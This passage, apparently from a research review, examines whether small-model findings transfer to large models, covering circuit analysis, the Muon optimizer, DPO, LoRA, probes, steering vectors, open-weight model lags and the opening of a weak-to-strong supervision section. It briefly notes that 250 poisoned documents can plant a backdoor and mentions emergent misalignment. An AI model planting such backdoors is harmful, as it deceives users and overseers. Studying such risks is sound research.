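Most circuit studies stop at about 8 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) applies the standard methods to DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla to study how it picks the letter of the right answer on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time, but versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters did no better than guessing.

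The methods also worked on the larger model. Of its 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the answer. When Lieberum's group patched in only those 45 components' activations from a question with a different answer, the model's output shifted most of the way to the new answer. Some of the 45 are "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right option and copy it.

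The explanation carried over less well. The group guessed that these heads look for the nth item in a list, whatever its label. When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the part of the heads that the group had isolated recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed not to contribute, though the model did badly on those questions. The group also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less overall.

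The smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task, so they had no circuit that could have predicted this one. Where both models can do a task, Shao's group offers a shortcut, a learned mapping from the important components of the small model to those of the larger one. Training the mapping still requires running the larger model. From Llama 3 1B to 3B, the mapped circuits scored 0.44 on average on tasks left out of the training, against 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for random mappings. On three of the six tasks, however, the direct method scored 0.28 or less, so beating it means little there. The mapping worked less well for larger jumps in size, and much less well for Qwen2.5.

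| Study | Largest model examined inside | Exists | Active | Explains the behaviour | Nothing new has taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 13 billion | yes | in examples | shown only in small models | argued by analogy |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 7 billion | yes | yes, on loss | not for learning from examples | evidence against |
| Tigges and colleagues | 2.8 billion | yes | yes | mostly, on simple tasks | partly, with some added heads |
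| Venkatesh | 7 billion | yes, with one disputed case | yes | not tested | not tested |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 70 billion | yes | yes | only for the labels A to D | no smaller circuit to compare |
| Shao and colleagues | 3 billion in the main test | similar components | yes | weakly | not tested |

The last column has the least support, but it matters most for predicting a frontier model from a small one. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, still describes it as an open question whether automated circuit searches are reliable and complete at frontier scale. A partial test that takes less compute is to ablate the known circuit in the largest available open-weight model and measure how much of the ability remains. If much of it does, as with the 3-billion-parameter model that still beat chance, the small model's circuit is at best part of the explanation.

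## Small-scale findings later tried on large models

Developers have already used a few findings from small models to train large ones, an experiment that outsiders can't afford. These cases show what failed at larger scale and how the developers fixed it. Researchers can also use the cases to check the trends and mechanisms they rely on when nobody has run the large experiment.

### Muon in small speed contests

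An optimizer is the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. Adam scales the change to each weight separately. AdamW does the same but also pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step (weight decay). Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, treats a hidden layer's weights as a matrix and transforms the whole update at once.

An update matrix is a sum of directions, each with its own strength. In transformers a few directions usually dominate. Muon evens out the strengths with a series of matrix multiplications, which have the effect of putting each strength x through this formula five times:

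f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, come out at about 0.68 and 0.71.

Jordan developed Muon for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Muon made the record run 1.35 times faster, and the next 12 records, set by seven researchers, all used it. The contest guards against a common fault in optimizer research, where inventors seldom tune the old method as carefully as their new one. Muon's steps take slightly longer than AdamW's, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per step could have taken the record by switching back. The blogger Neal quotes Jordan as saying that he trusts only speedruns.

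Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) point in *Muon* to a comparison on a model with 124 million parameters. In a larger test on eight H100s, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a target score in 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW. Jordan did not know whether the advantage would hold for models above 20 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, or whether Muon would help with fine-tuning.

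### What Moonshot had to change

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tried Muon on larger models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more tokens, and they made two changes to the optimizer.

1. They added weight decay, which the original Muon lacked. Without it, the weights and the layers' outputs kept growing. In a test with an 800-million-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, Muon without decay learned faster at first, but Muon with decay reached the lowest loss.
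2. They rescaled the updates. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry in a Muon update is 1/√max(A, B), which is 1/32 when the longer side is 1,024 and 1/64 when it is 4,096. Larger matrices therefore learn too slowly. Multiplying by √max(A, B) cancels this, and a further factor of 0.2 brings the updates to about the size of AdamW's.

The full rule became

W ← W − η × (0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λW)

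where W is the weight matrix, O is Muon's update, η is the learning rate and λ sets the weight decay. A developer can then reuse the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW. Like the width-dependent learning-rate rules of μP, the second change corrects for a quantity that drifts with matrix size, and Liu's group derived the drift mathematically. They found the need for weight decay only by training longer.

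They then trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with each optimizer, tuning AdamW's settings by grid search. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. Next they used Muon to train Moonlight, a sparse model that uses 2.24 billion of its 15.3 billion parameters on each token, and AdamW to train an otherwise identical model. After 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 46 times the compute of the largest run in the five-size comparison, the Muon model scored 37.2 against the AdamW model's 29.3 on a set of programming problems and 19.8 against 16.1 on competition mathematics. The two were almost level on MMLU, and the AdamW model led by 45.3 to 43.2 on one set of reasoning tasks.

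The best evidence in these histories comes from a twin run in which only the optimizer changed. But the comparison came about a fifth of the way through Moonlight's planned training, before the learning rate had fallen very far. According to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the ranking of two optimizers can flip late in training as the learning rate falls.

### How large the advantage is

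*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) also disputes the size of the gain. Optimizers like Muon were 1.4 times faster than well-tuned AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion, whereas Moonshot reported a speedup of nearly 2 times over a similar range of sizes. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on one widely copied recipe, so an untuned baseline could explain a gap this large. Moonshot did tune its baseline, though, so it is hard to tell which speedup a new developer should expect.

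In Moonshot's own fits, Muon's advantage also shrinks with scale. The fitted loss is 2.506 × C^−0.052 for Muon and 2.608 × C^−0.054 for AdamW, where C is compute. AdamW's loss falls slightly faster, so if both curves held, the compute Muon needs to reach the same loss would rise from 52% of AdamW's to about 57% after a tenfold increase in scale and 62% after another. The exponents are so close that a small error in either could remove or reverse this trend.

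Whatever the exact gain, developers have kept using Muon in much larger models. Moonshot used it for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with the same 0.2 factor as Moonlight, and DeepSeek-V4 uses 0.18, as *MeqMuon* (2026) notes. Microsoft used it for the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2.

Motif 3's developers saw attention scores grow under Muon, the same problem that Wortsman's group had reproduced in small models by raising the learning rate. *Motif 3* (2026) describes their fix. After every update, they check the largest score in each attention head. If it passes a threshold, they shrink that head's query and key weights until the score is back near the threshold. They took the idea from MuonClip, which the blogger chizkidd (2026) credits to Moonshot.

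Muon has been less useful for fine-tuning. When Liu's group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the model scored 85.8 on school mathematics problems with Muon and 89.8 with Adam. It also scored slightly lower with Muon on three other tests. A small laboratory that fine-tunes open-weight models therefore gains little from Muon.

Researchers also disagree about why Muon works. The usual explanation is that evening out the strengths lets a model learn from rare directions, but Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*, claim that random or even inverted strengths work just as well. If they are right, developers scaled up Muon while misunderstanding why it worked, and a larger experiment justified each step.

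Later refinements to Muon have run into the baseline problem that the speedrun was meant to solve. One proposal changes the strength of weight decay during training. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) retested it at three model sizes, from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters, after tuning the ordinary version equally well. About 10% of the reported gain remained at the smallest size, 13% at the middle size and 21% at the largest, so a test at only the smallest size would have understated the benefit at larger sizes.

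### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. DPO trains the language model without a reward model.

1. Suppose the ideal fine-tuned model π maximizes reward without straying too far from the starting model π₀. Then π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where r(y) is the reward for answer y, β sets how strongly the model must stay close to π₀, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
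2. Rearranging gives r(y) = β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β × ln Z.
3. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.
4. The probability that people prefer answer w to answer l then depends only on the two language models:

P(w preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))]))

Training adjusts π to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If π has doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the other's, and β is 1, the bracket is ln 4 and the formula gives 80%.

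None of these steps depends on model size, which is a reason to expect the method to run at any scale, though not necessarily to perform equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that DPO matched or beat existing methods with almost no tuning, but leaves open how it behaves on unfamiliar prompts and whether long training over-optimizes the implied reward. Either problem could depend on size. A developer who uses DPO on a large model learns whether it works there. To learn whether it works better than reinforcement learning, the developer also needs a matching model trained that way, just as Moonlight was compared with a matching model trained with AdamW.

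### Retests of published transformer changes

Most proposed improvements are never tried on large models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published transformer variants in one codebase at Google and found that most did not improve on a standard model of 223 million parameters. They held either the parameter count or the compute roughly constant in each comparison and left the training settings unchanged in nearly every case.

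The changes that did help were mainly small ones, larger or slower models, or inventions from the same codebase. SwiGLU, a different activation function (the simple formula that an MLP applies to its numbers), lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. RMSNorm, a simpler way of normalizing, lowered it from the same baseline to 1.821 and ran faster. This retest used models of 223 million parameters, and both changes have since become standard in the far larger Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

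To check whether its own work was at fault, Narang's group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and the six who replied found no errors. The group also tried 25 new configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the group's first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. But 25 configurations is a small search compared with the hundreds Lourie's group needed at small sizes. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. That is a reasonable test for busy engineers, but Muon might well have failed it without its added weight decay.

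These results are also mostly about whether a change transfers between codebases and tasks, and only partly about whether it transfers between model sizes. If a change fails at 223 million parameters in someone else's code, the cause may be a failure to reproduce the original result rather than the difference in size.

A comparison can also omit training time. If a new method needs 10% fewer steps but each step takes 10% longer, it reduces training time by only 1%. *No Train No Gain* (2023), by Kaddour and colleagues, re-examined training methods that their inventors had presented as efficient. Following that paper, Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?* compares the two optimizers at equal running time. An earlier comparison had run both for the same number of steps.

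### A gain that failed at 3 billion parameters

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the Narang exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*. They tested 19 changes in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, using a shared training recipe and 12 question sets. Three seeds of the unmodified model gave a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so they could tell which gains were larger than chance.

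With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. Zhao's group therefore divided the threshold by 19 (the Bonferroni correction). Two improvements passed, Softpick and HybridNorm. Softpick subtracts 1/n from each of the n attention shares and sets any negative result to zero, so shares of 67%, 24% and 9% become about 33%, 0 and 0. HybridNorm is a compromise between pre-norm and post-norm that normalizes before attention and after the MLP.

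The group then trained 3-billion-parameter models to test 12 of the changes. The table gives the percentage-point gain over the unmodified model for some of these changes.

| Change | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | training failed |
| QK-Norm (rescaled queries and keys) | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU, another activation function | +0.34 | +1.69 |
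| Sigmoid attention | −16.1 | −18.0 |

HybridNorm's training collapsed with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the normalization after the MLP, which is known to let activations build up as layers are added. The larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. The group deliberately kept the training recipe fixed, so retuning might have prevented the collapse.

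It is less clear that the gain HybridNorm lost was ever real. Zhao's group ran it once at 1.2 billion parameters and judged the result against the spread of three baseline runs, which are too few to estimate the spread well. A t-test that accounts for this gives about an 11% probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, before correcting for the 19 tests.

The results at 3 billion parameters also look better for small experiments than the paper's title implies. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, including two that had been within the noise at the smaller size, and both harmful changes stayed harmful. But all seven were compared with the same baseline run, so an unlucky run would have made every gain look too large. The ranking changed a lot, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. The 1.2-billion-parameter test predicted fairly well whether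 a change would help, but was poor at predicting which would help most.

Small tests can also lead researchers to reject a method that helps at scale. Attention residuals, a new way of connecting layers, lowered the 1.2-billion-parameter model's score by 6 points, although the Kimi team reports a benefit in a large sparse model. Zhao's group tested a simplified variant, so either size or the simplification could explain the difference.

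### Why these histories give no transfer rate

Counting the successes and failures above would not show how often small-scale findings carry over, because people learn about successes and failures in different ways. Suppose researchers find 1,000 effects in small models and 100 of them hold at large scale. If 80 of the successes become known but only 18 of the 900 failures do, a reader will find 98 case histories, 82% of them successes, although the true rate is 10%.

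Selection affects both which findings get tried and which results get published. Developers try only the small-scale results that already look promising, and often only those that suit their existing code. A company that abandons a method halfway through has little reason to write a paper about it. Closed developers also keep some of their successes secret, which shifts the count the other way by an amount outsiders don't know.

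Even with a complete record, people could still disagree about what counts as transfer. The October 2024 version of Muon lost part of its advantage in Moonshot's larger runs, and the version used to train Kimi K2 had weight decay and a different update rule. Most people call this a success because the core idea survived and the fixes were small, though a strict judge would call it a failure followed by a new invention.

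Case histories are better evidence about what goes wrong. A small laboratory can check its own models for problems such as weights that grow over long runs, updates whose size depends on the shape of a matrix, attention scores that grow uncontrollably, and normalization that fails in deeper networks.

### What a fair count would need

1. Choose the findings before anyone knows how they fare at scale, for example by drawing them at random from all the papers of one year. Narang's and Zhao's groups both chose their own sets, and Zhao's required a published test at 500 million parameters or more, which left out ideas that nobody had taken that far.
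2. Decide in advance what counts as success, including how much repair is allowed.
3. Tune the old method as thoroughly as the new one, at every size.
4. Run several seeds at the largest size as well as the smallest, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Measure abilities as well as loss. Sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4% in Zhao's test, yet accuracy fell by 16 points.
6. Publish every result, and record a collapsed training run as a failure.

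The number of findings would also have to be large. If 2 of 20 findings transferred, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 32%. Estimating a rate near 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 findings. Each of Zhao's 3-billion-parameter runs used 16 accelerators for about three days, so one run per finding would take about 160,000 accelerator-hours, or about $320,000 at $2 an hour, before any tuning or repeat seeds. A consortium of universities might pay for that, but it would only measure the transfer rate to 3 billion parameters, not to frontier scale.

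## Low-cost experiments on large open-weight models

Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so a group can study open-weight models hundreds of times larger than any it could train. Processing text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so running 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each through the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Meta used nearly five million times as much compute to train the model, and even the smallest Pythia model took more than 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train.

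Memory is the harder limit, because the GPUs must hold all the parameters at once. Most developers publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, but researchers can round them to 4 bits, or half a byte (quantization).

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB |
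| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

These figures leave out the working memory needed to process text. Four 24 GB graphics cards could hold the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with room to spare, but not the 405-billion-parameter one. Almost no university group could run the largest open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), an article on a report by Mozilla, puts the weights of Kimi K3 at about 1.56 TB and notes that Mozilla's configuration for the model lists 64 or more accelerators.

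Rounding also changes a model's answers slightly. A researcher who compares several sizes should store them all at the same precision, or the largest model may behave differently only because it was compressed.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every parameter takes much more memory than running the model. Adam keeps four numbers for each parameter (its value, its gradient and two running averages), which at 4 bytes each comes to 1,120 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a way around this called low-rank adaptation. The researcher freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, or adapter, for each weight matrix W:

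W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the rank. The constant α sets the strength of the add-on. Training starts with B at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but it can change W in at most r independent directions. For example, if r = 1, B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, −1), then BA has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). Whatever values B and A take during training, one row will always be a multiple of the other.

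A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 adapter for it has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% as many. If the adapters for a 70-billion-parameter model have 1% as many parameters as the model, they need about 11 GB during training. With the frozen weights stored at 4 bits, the total is about 46 GB before overheads. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters 10,000-fold but GPU memory only threefold, because the frozen weights must still be kept in memory.

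The saving in compute is smaller. For an N by N matrix W, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications each for the forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient of W. LoRA skips the gradient of W but adds 6Nr multiplications for the adapter. At N = 4,096 and r = 16, it takes 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

### When low-rank tuning matches full tuning

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate for each. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, adapters of high enough rank matched the loss of full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. The company sells LoRA fine-tuning, so it had an interest in this result, but others have reproduced parts of it.

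LoRA can match full fine-tuning if the adapters cover the MLPs, where most of the parameters are, and have enough capacity for the information in the training data. On Llama 3.1 8B, adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs alone, even though both had about 250 million parameters. The best learning rate was also about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, so anyone who copies the usual rate will probably conclude that LoRA is worse. In some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

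Researchers can roughly estimate whether an adapter has enough capacity for its training data. Earlier work suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical dataset contains at most about 1 bit of new information per token. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, so it can store about 6 million bits. Reinforcement learning supplies far less information, perhaps one bit for each attempt at a problem. One experiment used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which is 320,000 bits by this estimate, and a rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning.

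Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, tested adapters on writing clinical notes. With 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 tokens of output, so the dataset held at most 30 million bits. If the model was about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, ranks 1, 4 and 8 could store 6, 24 and 48 million bits, so the estimate correctly puts the cut-off between ranks 4 and 8. That may be partly luck, because the estimates of dataset information and adapter capacity are both crude. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a 4-billion-parameter model with little data, and again that it needed about ten times the learning rate.

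All these tests measured how well the model learned the intended task. Safety researchers often care more about side effects, such as emergent misalignment, which may differ even when the loss is equal. Nief and colleagues saw subliminal learning vanish under full fine-tuning, and in the LessWrong reply it returned only with far more examples. If a group wants its result to apply to models whose weights are all fine-tuned, it should at least repeat the experiment at several ranks, each with its own learning rate, and fully fine-tune one small model for comparison. Adapters also run out of capacity on datasets of pretraining scale, so experiments with them can't replace pretraining experiments.

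### Linear probes

A probe tests whether a model's internal activity contains some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher runs labelled statements through the model, records the activations h at one layer (4,096 numbers if the width is 4,096), and fits

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where p is the predicted probability that the statement is true. Only the weights w and the constant b are fitted. With w = (2, −1), b = −1 and h = (1, 0.5), for example, the exponent is −0.5 and p is 62%. The model itself doesn't change, and the records are small. At 2 bytes per number, the activations for 10,000 statements take 82 MB, so the fitting runs on a laptop.

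A probe with 4,097 fitted parameters can almost always separate 1,000 statements perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on statements it was not trained on, preferably about different subjects. If the true statements in the training set are mostly about geography and the false ones mostly about medicine, the probe may detect only the subject.

This is a particular problem in a size sweep because larger models are usually wider, which gives the probe more input dimensions. Its accuracy can therefore rise with size even if the models represent truth equally well. Compressing every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before fitting the probe makes the comparison fairer.

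A probe that passes these checks shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, just as an attention head can attend to the right token without affecting the answer.

### Steering vectors

To find out whether a direction in the activations affects behaviour, a researcher can push the model along it:

v = (average h on texts with the property) − (average h on texts without it)

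h′ = h + c × v

Suppose the property is politeness and the activations have two dimensions. If the polite texts average (3, 1) and the rude ones (1, 2), their difference is v = (2, −1). With a strength c of 0.5, adding cv changes an activation of (0, 2) to (1, 1.5), and the remaining layers continue from there. If the answers become more polite, the direction has a causal effect on politeness.

A steering vector can fail on many prompts even when its average effect is positive. Suppose steering raises a politeness score by 3 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 2 points on the other 30. The average gain is 1.5 points, but the vector lowers the score on 30% of prompts. Researchers should therefore report the share of prompts whose scores move in the intended direction along with the average, and test the vector on prompts unlike those used to build it. They should also test a random vector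 of the same length, because adding any large enough vector disturbs a model.

A steering vector taken from one model can't be added to a model of another width, so comparing model sizes requires a new vector for each one. If typical activations are ten times longer in the large model, a vector long enough to transform the small model's behavior may have no effect on the large one. Setting the vector's length to a fixed percentage of the typical activation length mostly avoids this problem, though the best percentage may also change with size.

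### Sparse autoencoders and the AxBench dispute

Both methods need labelled texts for each property. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to remove that need. An autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The d's are fixed directions, and training keeps most of the f's at zero for any given token. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something recognizable, such as legal language, and a researcher can steer the model by adding that direction to its activations. Training autoencoders for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so small groups usually download trained ones. The best-known set is Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

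*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) tests how well sparse autoencoders steer language models. Its subtitle states the result, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". One of the benchmark's templates asks a language model to answer an instruction plainly, and another asks it to work a given concept into the answer, even if that makes the answer less coherent. These pairs of answers isolate the concept well, but a method trained on them may also learn some of the incoherence.

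Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the benchmark had underestimated autoencoders. When they used a supervised procedure to choose and label the dictionary entries, autoencoders performed nearly as well as the benchmark's LoRA reference. They also found evidence that keeping very few entries active, which many researchers had thought important, may not be crucial for steering.

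The reply gives better support for the directions than for the original promise of autoencoders. If a researcher needs labelled examples to pick the right autoencoder entry, an alternative is a difference of averages, which takes minutes to compute from the same examples. Autoencoders may still be worth having when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for, but a steering benchmark can't measure that advantage. It makes sense for a group with little compute to try the least compute-intensive methods first, including asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

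### Remote access to activations

Groups that can't host a large model can use someone else's copy. The US National Science Foundation funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service for this purpose. Northeastern University developed it with a computing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

A researcher writes the experiment in Python with the NNsight package, for instance to add a vector to the output of layer 40 and return the probabilities of the next token. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, which runs them on GPUs that have already loaded the model and returns the results. Many researchers share one loaded copy, so nobody needs to rent dozens of GPUs for a few minutes of computation. NDIF's *NNsight* page offers free keys for remote use.

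In April 2026, NDIF's featured models included Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20B, and it could load others on request, including checkpoints. Probes and steering vectors suit this arrangement well because neither changes the stored weights. However, the largest featured model dates from 2024.

### Paid fine-tuning

Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, trains LoRA adapters on its own hardware and charges by the token. The prices below come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* as of November 2026. The last column gives the cost of one training run on 5,000 examples of 600 tokens each.

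| Model | Parameters | Active on each token | Price per million training tokens | One run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | $0.40 | $1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | $1.46 | $4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | $6.60 | $20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $14.58 | $44 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $96 |

Five seeds of an experiment and five of a control would cost $960 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. Generating 2,000 answers of 500 tokens with that model to test the results would add $25. For small models, renting GPUs may be cheaper. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), published on a competing company's blog, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw compute.

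At these prices, a size sweep across the four Qwen3.5 models that Tinker lists (4, 9, 35 and 397 billion parameters) would cost about $300 for ten runs at each size. But a trend line through the four points would mix the effects of size, architecture and post-training. The two smaller models use all their parameters on every token, while the two larger ones use only a fraction. The 35-billion model uses 3 billion per token, the fewest of the four. Tinker also offers it only as a base model, without the post-training that the 4- and 397-billion versions have had.

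Services also withdraw models. On 12 June 2026 Tinker retired all six of its Llama models, so a group that had used them would have to move elsewhere to repeat its experiment. The weights can still be downloaded, an advantage over closed models, but groups can no longer train them cheaply through Tinker.

### How far behind the frontier these models are

An experiment on a large open-weight model avoids most of the extrapolation that a small-model experiment needs. The remaining extrapolation depends on the gap between open and closed models, which Epoch AI measured as a time lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher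 than the earlier best model. On the same index, the average lag from 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

The newest figure is from December, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, had matched a score that a closed model reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

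The lag appears longer on particular skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and about as well as those released seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. The two studies used different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

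Forecasts of the lag have the same weakness as other extrapolated trends. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the shrinking gap on one popular index, and the line reached zero on that date. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days for the same day, on a related index from the same company. Dborin himself had warned against the forecast because the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

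All of these estimates may be too low. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to seven or eight. The post acknowledges that some of the difference could come from outside companies hosting open models badly. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so no public comparison includes them.

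A capability lag measured in months is a poor guide to the gap in training compute. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index and Grok 4 scores 147, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute to train. Kimi K2.5 is therefore a good stand-in for Grok 4 when studying behaviours that depend on capability, but not those that depend on training compute.

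Most small groups don't study the leading open models. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure when Meta released it, and two and a half years behind by December 2026. Gemma 2 9B, which Gemma Scope covers, scores 120 on Epoch AI's index, below the original GPT-4 of March 2023 at 126. So the methods that give the closest view of a model's internals are often available only for models far from the frontier.

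### What weights without training data cannot reveal

According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires of open-source models. Researchers can measure such a model's behavior but usually can't trace it to particular training texts.

Thinking Machines chose Llama 3.1 8B over Qwen models for its smaller reinforcement-learning tests on mathematics, though it used a Qwen model for a larger test. It avoided Qwen in the smaller tests because Alibaba's reports say that Qwen's pretraining data had improved its mathematics, so an improvement after training could have come partly from what the model already knew. Alibaba had mentioned the relevant data, but when a developer says nothing, a researcher may credit an experiment with knowledge the model already had.

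Several of the designs described earlier also become impossible without the training data. Researchers can't count how often a number appeared before the model learned to multiply it, or compare which texts a model memorized with when it saw them in training. To retrain the last 7% of training with one word changed, they would need the checkpoint and the data order as well as the data. A researcher who suspects a backdoor can't search the training text for the trigger, and 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor. Researchers also can't tell from the weights whether the developer trained on another model's answers. If it did, two open models that behave alike may have learned the behaviour from the same source, which makes them weaker evidence for a general trend.

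Post-training is another unknown, and researchers can separate its effects only if they have the base model, the version from before post-training. In November 2026, Tinker listed only two base models, the larger with 35 billion parameters. A group using Tinker therefore can't tell whether a behaviour of Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 came from pretraining or post-training.

Researchers can partly get around this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on texts that contain a certain idea and another copy on matched texts without it. Any difference between the two then comes from the idea, whatever was in the original training data. But this only shows the effect of adding the idea after pretraining. To learn how the model would have turned out without the idea, researchers have to pretrain a model on data that leaves it out, and the fully open models that outsiders can attempt this with are much smaller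 than the best open-weight ones.

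## Small models supervising larger ones

Some questions concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers can't answer them by studying even the best open-weight model. One is whether people could train a system much more capable than themselves. Developers currently reward a model for answers that people rate highly, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model wrote a million lines of complicated code, its reviewers might not know whether the code was safe to run.

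Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) scaled this problem down to existing models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A small model took the place of the human supervisor, and a larger one that of the future system. If the larger model ends up better than its supervisor, they call this weak-to-strong generalization. Unlike the supervisors in sandwiching experiments and oversight games, the small model gets no help with its judgements.

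### The steps of the experiment

For a task with yes/no answers, the procedure is as follows.

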